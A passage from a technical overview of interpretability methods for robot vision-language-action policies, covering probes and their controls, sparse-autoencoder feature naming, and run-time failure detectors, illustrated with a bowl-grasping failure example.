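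The effect varies between policies. Averaging made almost no difference to SmolVLA (66.4% against 67.2%), and it improved the results of another policy, X-VLA. For OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that produces continuous movements, success fell from 80% to 7%. The drop disappeared when the researchers added a correction to the original activations instead of replacing them. These experiments tested rebuilt activations, not probes, but they are a good reason to keep positions separate when a concept is about the timing of a movement. Averaging might still preserve a fact about the whole scene.

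### Symbolic states in OpenVLA

*Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* tested probes on tasks much like the bowl example. The researchers recorded five successful attempts at each of ten LIBERO tasks, which all involve moving a black bowl onto a plate. Programs labelled 224 possible facts about the objects, such as "the bowl is on the plate", and 12 about the action, such as "the bowl is grasped". The researchers dropped any fact that was true in less than 1% or more than 99% of the training frames. They trained 66 probes, one for object facts and one for action facts at each of 33 points in the network, from the input to the last layer.

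Probes at most layers were more than 90% accurate, but those at the input did much worse. The researchers had expected to find object facts in earlier layers and action facts in later ones, but saw no such pattern. They suspect the tasks were too similar. Only the two bowls changed places between tasks, and the robot always moved one of them to the plate.

Some of the remaining facts may also have been nearly always true or nearly always false, which would make the high accuracy less impressive. A bigger problem for failure reports is that every attempt succeeded. When a grasp works, "the gripper has closed" and "the bowl is grasped" become true at almost the same time. A probe for the second fact could detect only the first and still be right in nearly every test frame, but it would be wrong when the gripper closes on nothing.

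The probes' results went to DIARC, a cognitive architecture that served as the symbolic control system. While the robot moves, the probes at the best layer for each kind of fact update DIARC's beliefs. A screen shows the camera image next to the current facts, with newly true facts in green and newly false ones in red. Afterwards, the user can move a slider back through the attempt to see when each fact changed. DIARC could also detect contradictions, such as a bowl being both on the plate and inside a drawer. The researchers suggest that it might one day intervene in such cases, but they demonstrated only the monitoring.

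### Signs of a world model

Other probes predict the future from the policy's activations. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) used 66,931 steps from 400 LIBERO attempts. Their probes read OpenVLA's activations at four layers and predicted how the embedding of the scene, a vector that summarises the camera image, would change over the next 1 to 30 steps. The researchers had them predict the change rather than the future embedding itself because consecutive images are so similar that a probe could score well by copying the current embedding.

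| Steps ahead | R² of the best probe on test data, across four groups of tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 to 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.16 to 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.33 to 0.55 |
| 30 | 0.52 to 0.67 |

Predictions over more steps were more accurate because noise makes up most of the change over a single step. Probes worked best overall on the middle layers, and larger, nonlinear probes never did significantly better than linear ones. An early, less-trained version of OpenVLA showed little evidence of such predictions.

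Molinari and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that OpenVLA has an internal world model. Because the robot behaves as usual in these recordings, a probe could predict the scene 30 steps later from the task and how far along it is, without any information about what actions do. To test for a world model, the researchers would need to start from the same scene, have the robot take different actions, and check whether the predictions change correctly.

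### Controls

A probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with what the policy learned. The simplest control is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels, which no longer match the frames. If it still scores above chance on new attempts, the test is flawed. Molinari and colleagues did this 100 times for each of 123 probes, and none of the shuffled versions could predict anything. This rules out luck but doesn't show where the information came from.

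A stricter control uses an untrained copy of the policy, with the same structure but random weights. Ahmed and colleagues used this control for the physical robot with the pot and lid.

| Where the probe reads | Median AUROC, trained policy | Median AUROC, untrained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 0.998 | 0.87 |
| Action expert | 0.997 to 0.999 | 0.51 |

A probe can score 0.87 with random weights because the untrained backbone still receives the camera image and the joint readings, which π0.5 gets as part of its instruction. Random layers scramble this information without destroying it, so a probe can recover much of it. The control therefore shows that much of the 0.998 was available from the input and can't be credited to training. The action expert's result is stronger evidence of what training contributes. Its untrained copy scored no better than shuffled labels, so training must have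 brought the information there in a readable form.

The third control tests whether the concept could be read from the input alone. An engineer can train the same kind of probe on the joint angles, a summary of the image, or even the step number. Molinari and colleagues trained probes on the scene embeddings and found that adding the activations, or using them instead, always improved the predictions. The best 30-step probes used both the embeddings and the activations.

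Changing the input can reveal a shortcut that this comparison misses. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the first layer of π0.5's language model to predict how much of a task remained. Its predictions were very accurate, with an R² of 0.95. They then changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, but kept the images of the robot moving the pear. The predictions hardly changed, so the probe was probably using the images, not the task.

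They trained another probe at a later layer, this time including swapped instructions labelled as "no progress". It responded to the swaps, but its R² on normal instructions fell to 0.33. Even this probe may have learned to detect instructions that didn't match the images, since all the swapped examples had the same label.

The bowl task has a similar shortcut. If the bowl is always in the same place, a probe can learn to predict whether the gripper is near it from the arm's position alone, and that probe would fail if the bowl moved. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* avoids this by moving the arm and the object separately in the simulator, so that neither position predicts the other.

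### What a probe adds to a failure report

With probes that pass these controls, the engineer's report on the bowl failure could include this entry (the numbers are made up):

At step 61, the probe for "gripper closes next" gave 0.97 and the probe for "gripper near the bowl" gave 0.08. On new attempts, including missed grasps, their AUROCs were 0.99 and 0.98. For an untrained copy of the policy, the AUROCs were 0.52 and 0.84. We have not tested whether the closing command depended on either concept.

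Neither a video nor a saliency map can provide this. A probe can also predict a quantity, such as an object's position, instead of a probability. An engineer could use such a probe to find out that the bowl's position in the activations was within 5 mm of its real position.

Readings that contradict the camera need more care. In the example attempt, the probe starts to read "bowl grasped" at step 66, although the bowl is still on the table. Either the policy represented the grasp wrongly or the probe made a mistake. If the probe wrongly detects a grasp in 2% of frames without one, an attempt with 100 such frames will contain about two false readings even if the policy represents the grasp correctly throughout. Twenty false readings in a row would be stronger evidence that the policy is wrong, especially if the arm also lifts, though probe errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together.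 The report should therefore give the probe's error rate for missed grasps separately.

The main weakness of probes is that they can decode information the policy doesn't use. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) studied policies where probes could still decode the current target even though the instruction contributed relatively little to the action. A probe's reading can therefore suggest the cause of a failure, but an intervention has to confirm it.

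Probes also find only the concepts that someone thought to label. If the gripper closed early because the plate had reached a certain part of the image, and nobody had trained a probe for that, the robot's explanation would leave out the cause. Sparse autoencoders avoid this restriction by learning features from the activations without labels.

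## Finding and naming internal features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Each direction is called a feature, and the whole set is called a dictionary. Because training uses no labels, the features come without names, and working out what they mean is harder than finding them.

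### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder turns an activation x into a code, a list with one number per feature:

f(x) = ReLU(Wx + b)

Training sets W and b, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code:

x̂ = c + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₘuₘ

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activation, c is a constant vector, uᵢ is the direction of feature i, and αᵢ is how strongly that feature is on (its number in the code times a learned scale). Training adjusts both parts to minimise this loss over millions of recorded activations:

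L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + … + αₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity term, which grows with every feature that is on, and λ sets its weight.

The earlier superposition example shows why the loss needs both terms. It had three directions in two coordinates, and the activation (0.5, −0.87) meant that the gripper was near the bowl and about to close. The decoder can rebuild this activation exactly from either of these codes:

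| Code | Near the bowl | Bowl grasped | Closes next | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Code B wrongly includes "bowl grasped". Both codes have zero reconstruction error, but the sparsity term favours code A because its sum is smaller.

The weight λ controls the tradeoff between an accurate code and a short one. With these three directions, the code with the lowest loss sets both correct features to 1 − λ, and the error is λ². If λ is 0.1, both features are at 0.9 and the error is 0.01. If λ is 0.5, they are at 0.5 and the error is 0.25. Once λ reaches 1, both are off and the code is empty. λ therefore needs to be high enough to keep codes short enough to read, but low enough that they don't leave things out.

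Ahmed and colleagues tried several values for OpenVLA and chose the one that left about 50 features active at each position. Their dictionary had 16,384 features, four times the number of coordinates in the layer.

### Reading a frame as a short list

Ahmed and colleagues call their method MIND (Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Diagnosis). They explain it with a toy code of six numbers, (0.8, 0, 1.2, 0, 0, 0.5), for a frame in which the arm is still coming down towards the black bowl.

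| Feature | Name | Kind of concept | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arm approaching the bowl | State | 0.8 |
| 2 | Gripper near the bowl | State | 0 |
| 3 | Gripper closing next | Decision | 1.2 |
| 4 | Bowl grasped | State | 0 |
| 5 | Bowl lifted | State | 0 |
| 6 | Arm going down next | Decision | 0.5 |

The active features in this frame indicate that the arm is approaching the bowl, that it will keep moving down, and that the gripper is about to close. The feature for "gripper near the bowl" is not active, which suggests that the gripper will close too early.

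A real frame gives a much longer list, because about 50 features are active at each of hundreds of positions. Most of these features have no name. MIND encodes each position separately, so the position where a feature is active also helps with interpreting it. A feature that is active where the policy produces the gripper command probably relates to that command.

### Naming features by inspection

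The usual way to name a feature is to look at the frames where it is strongest and describe what they have in common. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, did this for OpenVLA and two versions of π0.5, one trained on LIBERO and the other on DROID, a large collection of real robot recordings. They averaged each frame's activations over all positions before fitting the SAE. They kept a fixed number of the largest values in each code, 100 for the backbone, instead of using a sparsity weight.

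The researchers plotted the strongest features of a randomly chosen attempt over time, next to the camera images. For each promising feature, they searched the dataset for the ten attempts where it was strongest and checked whether it activated at the same kind of moment in each. One feature activated when the hand was above an object, just before the grasp. Another activated at each grasp and each placement, so it appeared twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two.

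They tested some names by adding a feature's direction to the activations while a simulated robot moved. When they added the pre-grasp feature, the arm went to the object and hovered above it without picking it up, which fits the name. But many other features with an equally clear pattern had little effect on the robot or affected it unpredictably.

The researchers judged 95 of 120 randomly chosen features (79%) to be interpretable, a broad category that includes even a feature that activates only in one particular kitchen scene. Swann and colleagues point out that a learned direction is not guaranteed to match a single human concept.

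Swann and colleagues looked at further attempts before they labelled a feature as general, so Ahmed and colleagues are not quite fair when they object that nobody tested these names on attempts outside the inspection. But Swann and colleagues judged the match by eye, so an engineer who reads "about to grasp" in a failure report wouldn't know how often that name is wrong.

### Tying features to task events

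Inspecting thousands of features by hand takes too long. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, automated the search by starting from what the robot does:

1. **Find key moments.** A program reduces the hand's path to as few points as possible while keeping the straight lines between them close to the real path. This gives about four to seven moments per attempt.
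2. **Group them into events.** The program groups similar moments from different attempts at the same task, using the camera images, the hand's position, the gripper's state and the time. It keeps only groups that occur in at least half of the attempts.
3. **Score every feature.** For the five steps before and after each moment, the program compares the feature's values with three shapes: a brief peak, a step up and a step down. It subtracts the average first, so a feature that stays at the same level scores zero.

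A feature that switches on as the gripper closes would score highly. To test the scores, Jin and colleagues silenced the top features one at a time and measured how often the robot still succeeded on LIBERO. The ranges below cover four layers.

| Features silenced | OpenVLA | π0.5 backbone | π0.5 action expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 97% | 96% |
| Best match to events | 49% | 94–96% | 0–15% |
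| Highest average activity | 64% | 94–97% | 0% |
| Random | 69% | 96% | 73–96% |

In OpenVLA, features chosen by event score mattered more than the most active ones. In π0.5's action expert, silencing almost any strong feature stopped the policy from working, so the result provides little information about events.

Even in OpenVLA, the features were not specific to the task they came from. In a separate test, silencing a feature chosen for an event in one task lowered success on that task by 17.8 percentage points and on a different task by 17.3. Jin and colleagues suggest that many of these features are used for actions that tasks share, such as reaching or grasping.

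This method links a feature to a moment in the task but does not fully establish what the feature means. A vision-language model wrote short descriptions of the OpenVLA events, not of individual features, and Jin and colleagues say that the meaning of single features is still unclear. The method finds moments from the hand's path alone, so it can miss failures such as an object slipping out of the gripper. It also drops events that occur in fewer than half of the attempts, so it could discard a rare failure such as the gripper closing on nothing.

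### Testing names with a fixed rule

In MIND, the possible names come first. Ahmed and colleagues fixed a list of state and decision concepts before examining any feature, and a simulator or sensors labelled the frames. A rule then compares the frames where a feature fires with the frames where each concept is true:

precision = firings where the concept is true / all firings

recall = firings where the concept is true / all frames where the concept is true

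A feature fires when its value exceeds a set fraction of its highest value during SAE training. The naming procedure tests fractions of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, because weak activations often occur in many unrelated frames. A concept qualifies as a name if precision is at least 0.9, recall is at least 0.05 and the feature fires at least 50 times. If several concepts or fractions qualify, the procedure uses the combination with the highest recall.

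A hypothetical feature has two candidate names. "Gripper closes next" is true in 2,000 of the frames used for naming, and "gripper near the bowl" is true in 3,000.

| Fraction | Firings | Closes next: precision | Closes next: recall | Near the bowl: precision | Near the bowl: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
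| 0.3 | 300 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.09 |

Three combinations qualify: "closes next" at 0.2 and 0.3, and "near the bowl" at 0.3. "Closes next" at 0.2 has the highest recall, so it becomes the name.

The rule then checks this name on held-out attempts, which were not used to choose it. The fraction stays at 0.2 and the same minimum values apply. The firings must also come from at least five attempts, with no more than half from any one attempt. Suppose the feature fires in 260 frames across 14 held-out attempts, with at most 40 in any one attempt, and "closes next" is true in 239 of those frames. Precision is 0.92. If the concept is true in 1,100 held-out frames, recall is 0.22 and the name passes the check.

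This name is informative when the feature fires, because its precision is high. Its recall is low, so we can infer very little from the feature being off. It is off in 78% of the frames where the gripper is about to close. The same applies to "gripper near the bowl" in the early-closure explanation. If the only feature with that name had a recall of 0.05, it would be off in 95% of the frames where the gripper was near the bowl. A report that relies on a feature being off should therefore give its recall.

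The precision also applies only at the fraction tested. MIND's alarm counts a feature as on whenever its value is above zero. In the example, that would lower the precision from 0.92 to 0.60.

### How the names compare with simpler methods

This rule could assign names by chance, so Ahmed and colleagues also applied it to single activation coordinates and to random directions. The table shows how many names remained valid on held-out attempts, counting features for OpenVLA and distinct concepts for the other policies.

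| Policy and task | SAE features | Single coordinates | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 15–31 decision, 13–28 state | 0 | 0 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 37–39 | 22–29 | 14 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 16–23 | 12–14 | 12 |
| π0.5, four LIBERO tasks | 42–53 | 13–16 | 8–11 |
| π0.5, physical pot and lid | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5, physical cups | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The ranges cover different task groups, SAE training runs, or signs of a coordinate. The physical robot's counts are for concepts read at the last word of the instruction.

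None of OpenVLA's neurons, the individual units inside its layers, could be named either. For 29 of 30 combinations of concept and layer, the best SAE feature was more precise than the best neuron, typically about three times as precise. When an SAE was fitted to an untrained copy of OpenVLA, 84% of the SAE's features went unused, and none of the rest could be given a name that held up. The names therefore depend on something the policy learned.

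SAE features do not always have a clear advantage over single coordinates. On the bell task, one SAE training run found features that matched 16 concepts, while single coordinates matched up to 14. On the physical robot, the researchers also tested the action expert at the start of its refinement, when its input is still noise. At that stage, single coordinates matched four concepts on each task and SAE features matched none.

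The rule is also too easy to pass for some concepts. Thousands of random directions in the physical robot's action expert passed it for concepts that are true at every action position at once, such as an open hand. Ahmed and colleagues counted these concepts separately. A name that passes the rule is convincing only if random directions fail for the same concept.

### Are most features memorised?

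Swann and colleagues distinguish general features, which activate during the same kind of event across many attempts, from memorised features, which are specific to one attempt, scene or narrow task. They labelled 15 features of each kind by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest.

| Policy and data | Features | General | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 9,389 | 42 | 0.4% |
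| π0.5 backbone, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 2.6% |
| π0.5 backbone, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 10.8% |

They concluded that most features are memorised and that more varied training data leads to more general ones. The OpenVLA result warrants some caution because, according to the paper, the policy was trained on LIBERO-Spatial but the activations came from LIBERO-Goal.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that the low shares result from averaging over positions and naming by hand. Averaging could hide a lot, because a frame in π0.5 has about 790 positions, 768 of them image patches, and a fact represented only at the last word of the instruction would make up about 1/790 of the average. The averaging experiments by Grant and colleagues also support this for some policies.

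However, the two studies do not measure the same thing. Swann and colleagues' classifier for LIBERO computes

P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89n + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r)

where n is how many times the feature comes on per attempt, c is the share of attempts in which it comes on at all, a is its average peak strength, r is the share of the attempt for which it stays on each time, and σ turns the sum into a probability. Suppose a feature comes on exactly once in every attempt, when the robot grasps the bowl, and stays on until the robot puts it down. With n = 1, c = 1, a = 0.1 and r = 0.4, the probability is 0.35, so the classifier calls it memorised. MIND's rule would accept the same feature as a nearly perfect match for "bowl grasped".

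Swann and colleagues acknowledge that they probably undercount general features for this reason. One feature, apparently for the robot's starting pose, activated near the start of 73% of LIBERO attempts but still counted as memorised. A DROID feature for grasping many kinds of lids also counted as memorised, partly because few of the tasks involve a lid. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses the same four measures and three others to compare VLAs with policies that also predict future images, so it may have some of the same bias.

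MIND's test is easier in another way. For OpenVLA, the held-out attempts involved new starting scenes and a tenth task that Ahmed and colleagues had not used to fit or name features. But all ten tasks in LIBERO-Spatial share one basic scene, as do all ten in LIBERO-Object. A feature that works only in one of these scenes could pass MIND's test, although Swann and colleagues might call it memorised.

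The shares for OpenVLA also differ less than one would expect from the dispute. MIND found 28 to 59 features whose names held on held-out attempts. That is at most 0.4% of the 16,384 features in the dictionary, about the same as Swann and colleagues' share of general features. The other features are not necessarily memorised, since they may represent something that is not on the list of concepts. Far more features received names on π0.5, 4,425 across both streams and three layers, but they cover only 31 concepts, and some of the names may not hold on held-out attempts.

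No experiment has isolated the effect of averaging. Swann and colleagues kept the words of the instruction separate and found the features less interpretable, with fewer than ten general ones per layer. But they still averaged the image patches, had little data, and did not include the action positions. A better test would fit one SAE to averaged activations and another to separate positions from the same recordings, then apply both the classifier and MIND's rule to each.

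A feature name that holds for this policy in this scene may be enough for a report on the bowl failure. An engineer who wants to use the same names in a new kitchen would need evidence from other scenes. Memorised features could also be useful. Swann and colleagues suggest a monitor that warns when a policy relies on them, which might help detect a gripper replaying an old path.

### What the features leave out

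A sparse autoencoder never rebuilds an activation exactly. On LIBERO-Spatial, MIND's features left 19.5% of the variance in OpenVLA's activations unexplained on the frames used for fitting and 22.3% at new starting positions. In the physical robot's action expert, the unexplained share was 31 to 43%. The cause of a failure could lie in this unexplained part, where no feature would show it.

Even a small part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct can also matter. Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations with their own SAE's reconstructions while the policy ran. At a middle layer, the SAE explained 99.9% of the variance, but the policy's success rate fell from 68% to zero. At the last layer, the success rate was 35%. They think small errors shift OpenVLA's movements into the wrong bins and then add up from step to step. π0.5, which doesn't use bins, still succeeded in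 at least 95% of attempts at every layer tested.

The names also depend on the list of concepts. An SAE might learn a feature for the plate's position in the image, but if the list has no such concept, the rule will leave the feature unnamed or give it the name of something that usually happens at the same time. Probes have the same weakness, but with an SAE the unnamed feature still exists, so an engineer could look for unnamed features that activate just before early closures and inspect them by hand.

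Retraining an SAE from a different random start gives a somewhat different dictionary. Two runs on OpenVLA shared 81 to 83% of their named features, and 73% of the shared features had the same name in both, so only about 60% of the named features reappeared under the same name. On the physical robot, a second run recovered 86 to 100% of the features whose names held. Jin and colleagues found less agreement among the five features that best matched task events, with at most two of the five matching between runs. An engineer could therefore train a second SAE and check whether it also shows "gripper closes next" before "gripper near the bowl".

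## Detecting a failure and tracing the alarm to named features

Named features turn each frame into a list of facts, but an attempt can have hundreds of frames, and most of them look normal. A run-time failure detector finds the moment worth examining while the robot is still moving. It gives every step a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. An observer can score the steps from video, but the detectors below use the policy's activations.

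### Onset, false alarms and delay

The failure onset is the step at which an attempt goes wrong, and the delay is the number of steps from the onset to the alarm. A false alarm is an alarm during an attempt that succeeds. A good detector raises few false alarms and has a short delay, so the robot can stop before it does damage.

The onset of a failure is easy to find when a robot drops something, but harder when an expected event never happens. Ahmed and colleagues set a deadline for each stage of a task, the step by which 90% of successful attempts had reached that stage. The onset is the deadline for the first stage the failed attempt never reaches, or the last time the robot drops the object if that comes earlier. Suppose 90% of successful attempts have the bowl in the gripper by step 75. If the robot never grasps the bowl, the onset is step 75, even though the closing command that caused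 the miss appeared at step 61. An alarm at step 65 would therefore be correct even though it came before the onset.

Researchers usually set the threshold using successful attempts. An engineer could record the highest score in each of 100 successful attempts. If only five of those scores exceed 0.8, a threshold of 0.8 should cause false alarms in about 5% of future successes. Conformal prediction uses this idea to guarantee a limit on the false alarm rate, provided that new attempts come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold.

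The length of an attempt can make a detector look better than it is. Failed attempts in LIBERO always run to the step limit, so a detector that only counted steps could separate them perfectly from successes. *SAFE* (2025) avoids this by scoring all LIBERO attempts at a task only up to the length of the shortest one.

### Detectors that give only a score

SAFE takes the activation from the policy's last layer at each step. In one version, a small network g turns each activation e into a number between 0 and 1, and the score is the running total:

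s(t) = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

This total can only rise, so SAFE uses a threshold that changes over time. SAFE was trained on successful and failed attempts at several tasks, then tested on further attempts at those tasks and on new tasks.

| Policy and test | AUROC, tasks used in training | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.74 | 0.73 |
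| π0-FAST (a version of π0 that outputs movements as tokens), LIBERO | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A reimplementation of π0, SimplerEnv (simulated copies of real robot set-ups) | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The average on new tasks was 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best of the simpler methods, which measured how close an activation was to those from earlier successes and failures. OpenVLA's own uncertainty about its action tokens was almost useless, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.54 on new tasks.

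The developers attribute SAFE's success on new tasks to a "failure zone", a region of activations that failing attempts enter regardless of the task. They saw it most clearly for π0-FAST on LIBERO, where most failures looked alike, with the arm moving unstably and leaving the camera's view. On a physical robot with 13 more varied tasks, they found no clear zone, and no detector scored above 0.64 on new tasks. The guarantee on false alarms also weakened in three of the five test settings, where successful attempts at new tasks set off more alarms than the chosen rate allowed.

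SAFE learns only from the outcome of each attempt, so every step of a failed attempt is labeled a failure, including the early steps where nothing was wrong. Park, Li and colleagues argue in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that these labels obscure when the failure signal appears.

Other detectors need no failed attempts. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two signals. The first measures how far the last-layer activations are from those on the policy's training data, using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each coordinate normally varies. For example, a deviation of 1 adds (1/2)² = 0.25 to the squared distance in a coordinate that normally varies by about 2, but (1/0.1)² = 100 in an unrelated coordinate that normally varies by about 0.1. The detector calculates the distance separately for each action position and keeps the largest value. The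 action expert starts from random noise, which would change its activations even if the scene stayed the same, so the detector uses the same noise every time.

The second signal measures how much the planned movements change when π0.5 replans. The model carries out only the first few movements of each chunk before it plans again, so the detector can compare the unused part of the old plan with the new one. It divides the difference by how far the hand is about to move, because a 1 cm disagreement matters more in a slow, precise movement. It then averages over time, giving each new reading a weight of 0.1, so a single change of plan has little effect.

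Seligmann and colleagues tested both signals on physical robots, with about 80 attempts per task. The table shows their results for π0.5, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | Unusual activations | Disagreeing plans | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack T | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Blocks | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Mixer | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Kitchen | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
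| Drawer | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Cups | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

On Blocks, Mixer and Kitchen, adding the activations to the plans made detection worse. But the activations tended to give earlier warnings and were more useful when the robot kept repeating the same action. Using both signals lengthened a planning step of π0.5 from 77 to 78 milliseconds.

An engineer can see which of the two signals caused the alarm, but not what the policy represented. Seligmann and colleagues also warn that the detector can miss failures when the activations and plans both look normal, such as when a robot confidently stops. The bowl failure could be one of these if the policy closes the gripper early without changing its plan.

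*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) shows that a detector can have a high AUROC and still raise too many alarms. Mahato and Ren covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which reduced OpenVLA's success rate on five LIBERO tasks from 57% to 17%. A linear probe on a middle layer then distinguished the last steps before a failure from other steps in failed attempts, with an AUROC of 0.972. When they shifted the image instead, without retraining the probe, the AUROC fell to 0.689. Even the higher figure doesn't show that the probe can predict failures in new attempts, because the training and test attempts shared tasks, starting scenes and a random seed.

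The probe raised an average of 3.32 warnings per attempt with unaltered images. Some may have been justified, since OpenVLA often fails on these tasks. But an attempt has hundreds of steps, so even a small error rate per step can produce several false warnings.

### Detectors that indicate what changed

A detector can be more informative if its inputs already have a meaning. In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models* (presented at ICML 2026), Yang and Mokalla trained probes to read the direction of the upcoming movement and the state of the gripper from π0.5's action expert. They tested whether the probes' confidence was related to failure on LIBERO. Confidence about the direction was the strongest signal. Summaries of the attention weights were also predictive, and the gripper probes were weaker.

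An engineer could learn from this that the direction of movement had become hard to read from the activations, which is more informative than a score alone. But the study summarised whole attempts, so it doesn't show how early a warning would come. The weaker gripper signal is also a concern for the bowl failure, because the error there was in the gripper command.

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, recorded 500 attempts by OpenVLA at ten long LIBERO tasks, averaged the activations over the image patches, and fitted a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features to the results. A classifier then predicted the outcome from each feature's average over the last 40 steps. It reached an AUROC of 0.81 on held-out attempts, compared with 0.80 for a classifier given the original activations.

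They also checked whether the warnings came early enough to be useful. To estimate the chance of success at saved moments in each attempt, they restored the simulator to each moment and let the policy continue from there several times. They defined the point of no return as the moment after which this estimate stays at or below 10%. Before this point, the AUROC was 0.71 for the features and 0.65 for the original activations, but the uncertainty intervals overlapped.

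| Alarm when the predicted chance of failure reaches | False alarms among successes | Failures with an alarm before the point of no return | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

None of these settings would work well in practice. At the strictest one, the robot gets no useful warning for two thirds of its failures and still interrupts one success in seven. Part of the AUROC may also come from the classifier recognising the task rather than signs of failure. OpenVLA put a book in its compartment in 80% of attempts but put both moka pots on the stove in only 12%, so a classifier could beat chance by giving every moka pot attempt a high failure score.

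Rogers and colleagues then looked for features strongly linked to the outcome. For each feature, they took the 30 attempts in which it was most active. For feature 480, 29 of the 30 were failures, and it was usually active while the robot stood almost still near its target. A program found the moment when the feature's activation rose most, and a vision-language model described the video around it. To test the descriptions, they had a model use them to predict where each feature would be active in new clips. The average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 for shuffled descriptions. One description did worse than chance, at 0.42.

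These descriptions express what changed in terms of what the camera shows. One, for example, describes a gripper hovering near the handle of a pot without moving it. The features come from image positions at the start of the language model (layer 0), so they may mostly reflect the scene and contain little about the coming action. Such a description would therefore reveal no more about the cause of the bowl failure than a video does.

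### MIND's five numbers per feature

MIND's monitor, by contrast, uses only features whose names refer to state or decision concepts. At each step, it keeps five numbers per named feature:

- whether the feature is on at any position
- the share of the last 4 frames in which it was on
- the same share for the last 16 frames
- the same share for the last 64 frames
- the switching rate, which is how often it turned on or off during the last 16 frames

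The table shows these numbers for three invented histories, each ending with the feature on.

| History of the feature | On now | Last 4 | Last 16 | Last 64 | Switching rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Came on three frames ago | 1 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Turns on or off at every frame | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| On for the last 64 frames | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

When Ahmed and colleagues removed the last four numbers, the monitor had only the current frame and could not distinguish a flicker from a lasting decision. Its AUROC for OpenVLA fell from 0.89 to 0.81 on LIBERO-Object and from 0.92 to 0.79 on LIBERO-Goal.

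The monitor combines all these numbers, z, into a linear score:

s = w · z + w₀

Training chooses the weights w and the constant w₀ so that frames from failed attempts score high and frames from successful ones score low. Unlike SAFE, it uses only the frames from the onset onwards in each failed attempt. The threshold is the score at which 5% of the successful training attempts would raise an alarm, and the score must stay above it for three frames in a row to trigger one.

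### Splitting the score by concept

Because the score is a weighted sum, the monitor can compare it with the average score of a successful frame, s̄, and divide the difference exactly:

s − s̄ = Σ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

Here z̄ⱼ is the average of number j over successful frames. Each term is large if its number is far from normal and has a large weight. Adding up the terms for all features that share a name gives that concept's contribution.

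In an invented variant of the bowl failure, the gripper closes short of the bowl, the arm hovers over the table, and the "bowl grasped" feature never activates. Only three numbers differ from their averages.

| Number | Average in successes | Now | Weight | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Gripper closes next", last 16 frames | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 | 1.0 | 29% |
| "Bowl grasped", last 64 frames | 0.60 | 0 | −3 | 1.8 | 53% |
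| "Arm goes down next", switching rate | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 18% |

The contributions add up to 3.4, so if an average successful frame scores −2, this frame scores 1.4. A lasting decision to close the gripper accounts for 29% of that 3.4-point rise, the absent grasp for 53%, and the unsteady decision to move down for 18%.

This split explains why the alarm went off, but not why the robot acted as it did. The absent grasp has the largest share, but it resulted from the gripper closing early, so it can't have caused that. A large weight means only that a change is typical of failed attempts, and an effect of the failure can be more typical than its cause. The order in which the features came on is more informative here, because "gripper closes next" came on before "gripper near the bowl".

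A false internal state can also hide a failure. In the original example attempt, "bowl grasped" wrongly came on at step 66. With the weights above, this would lower the score, because the monitor associates that feature with success. The alarm might then come later or not at all.

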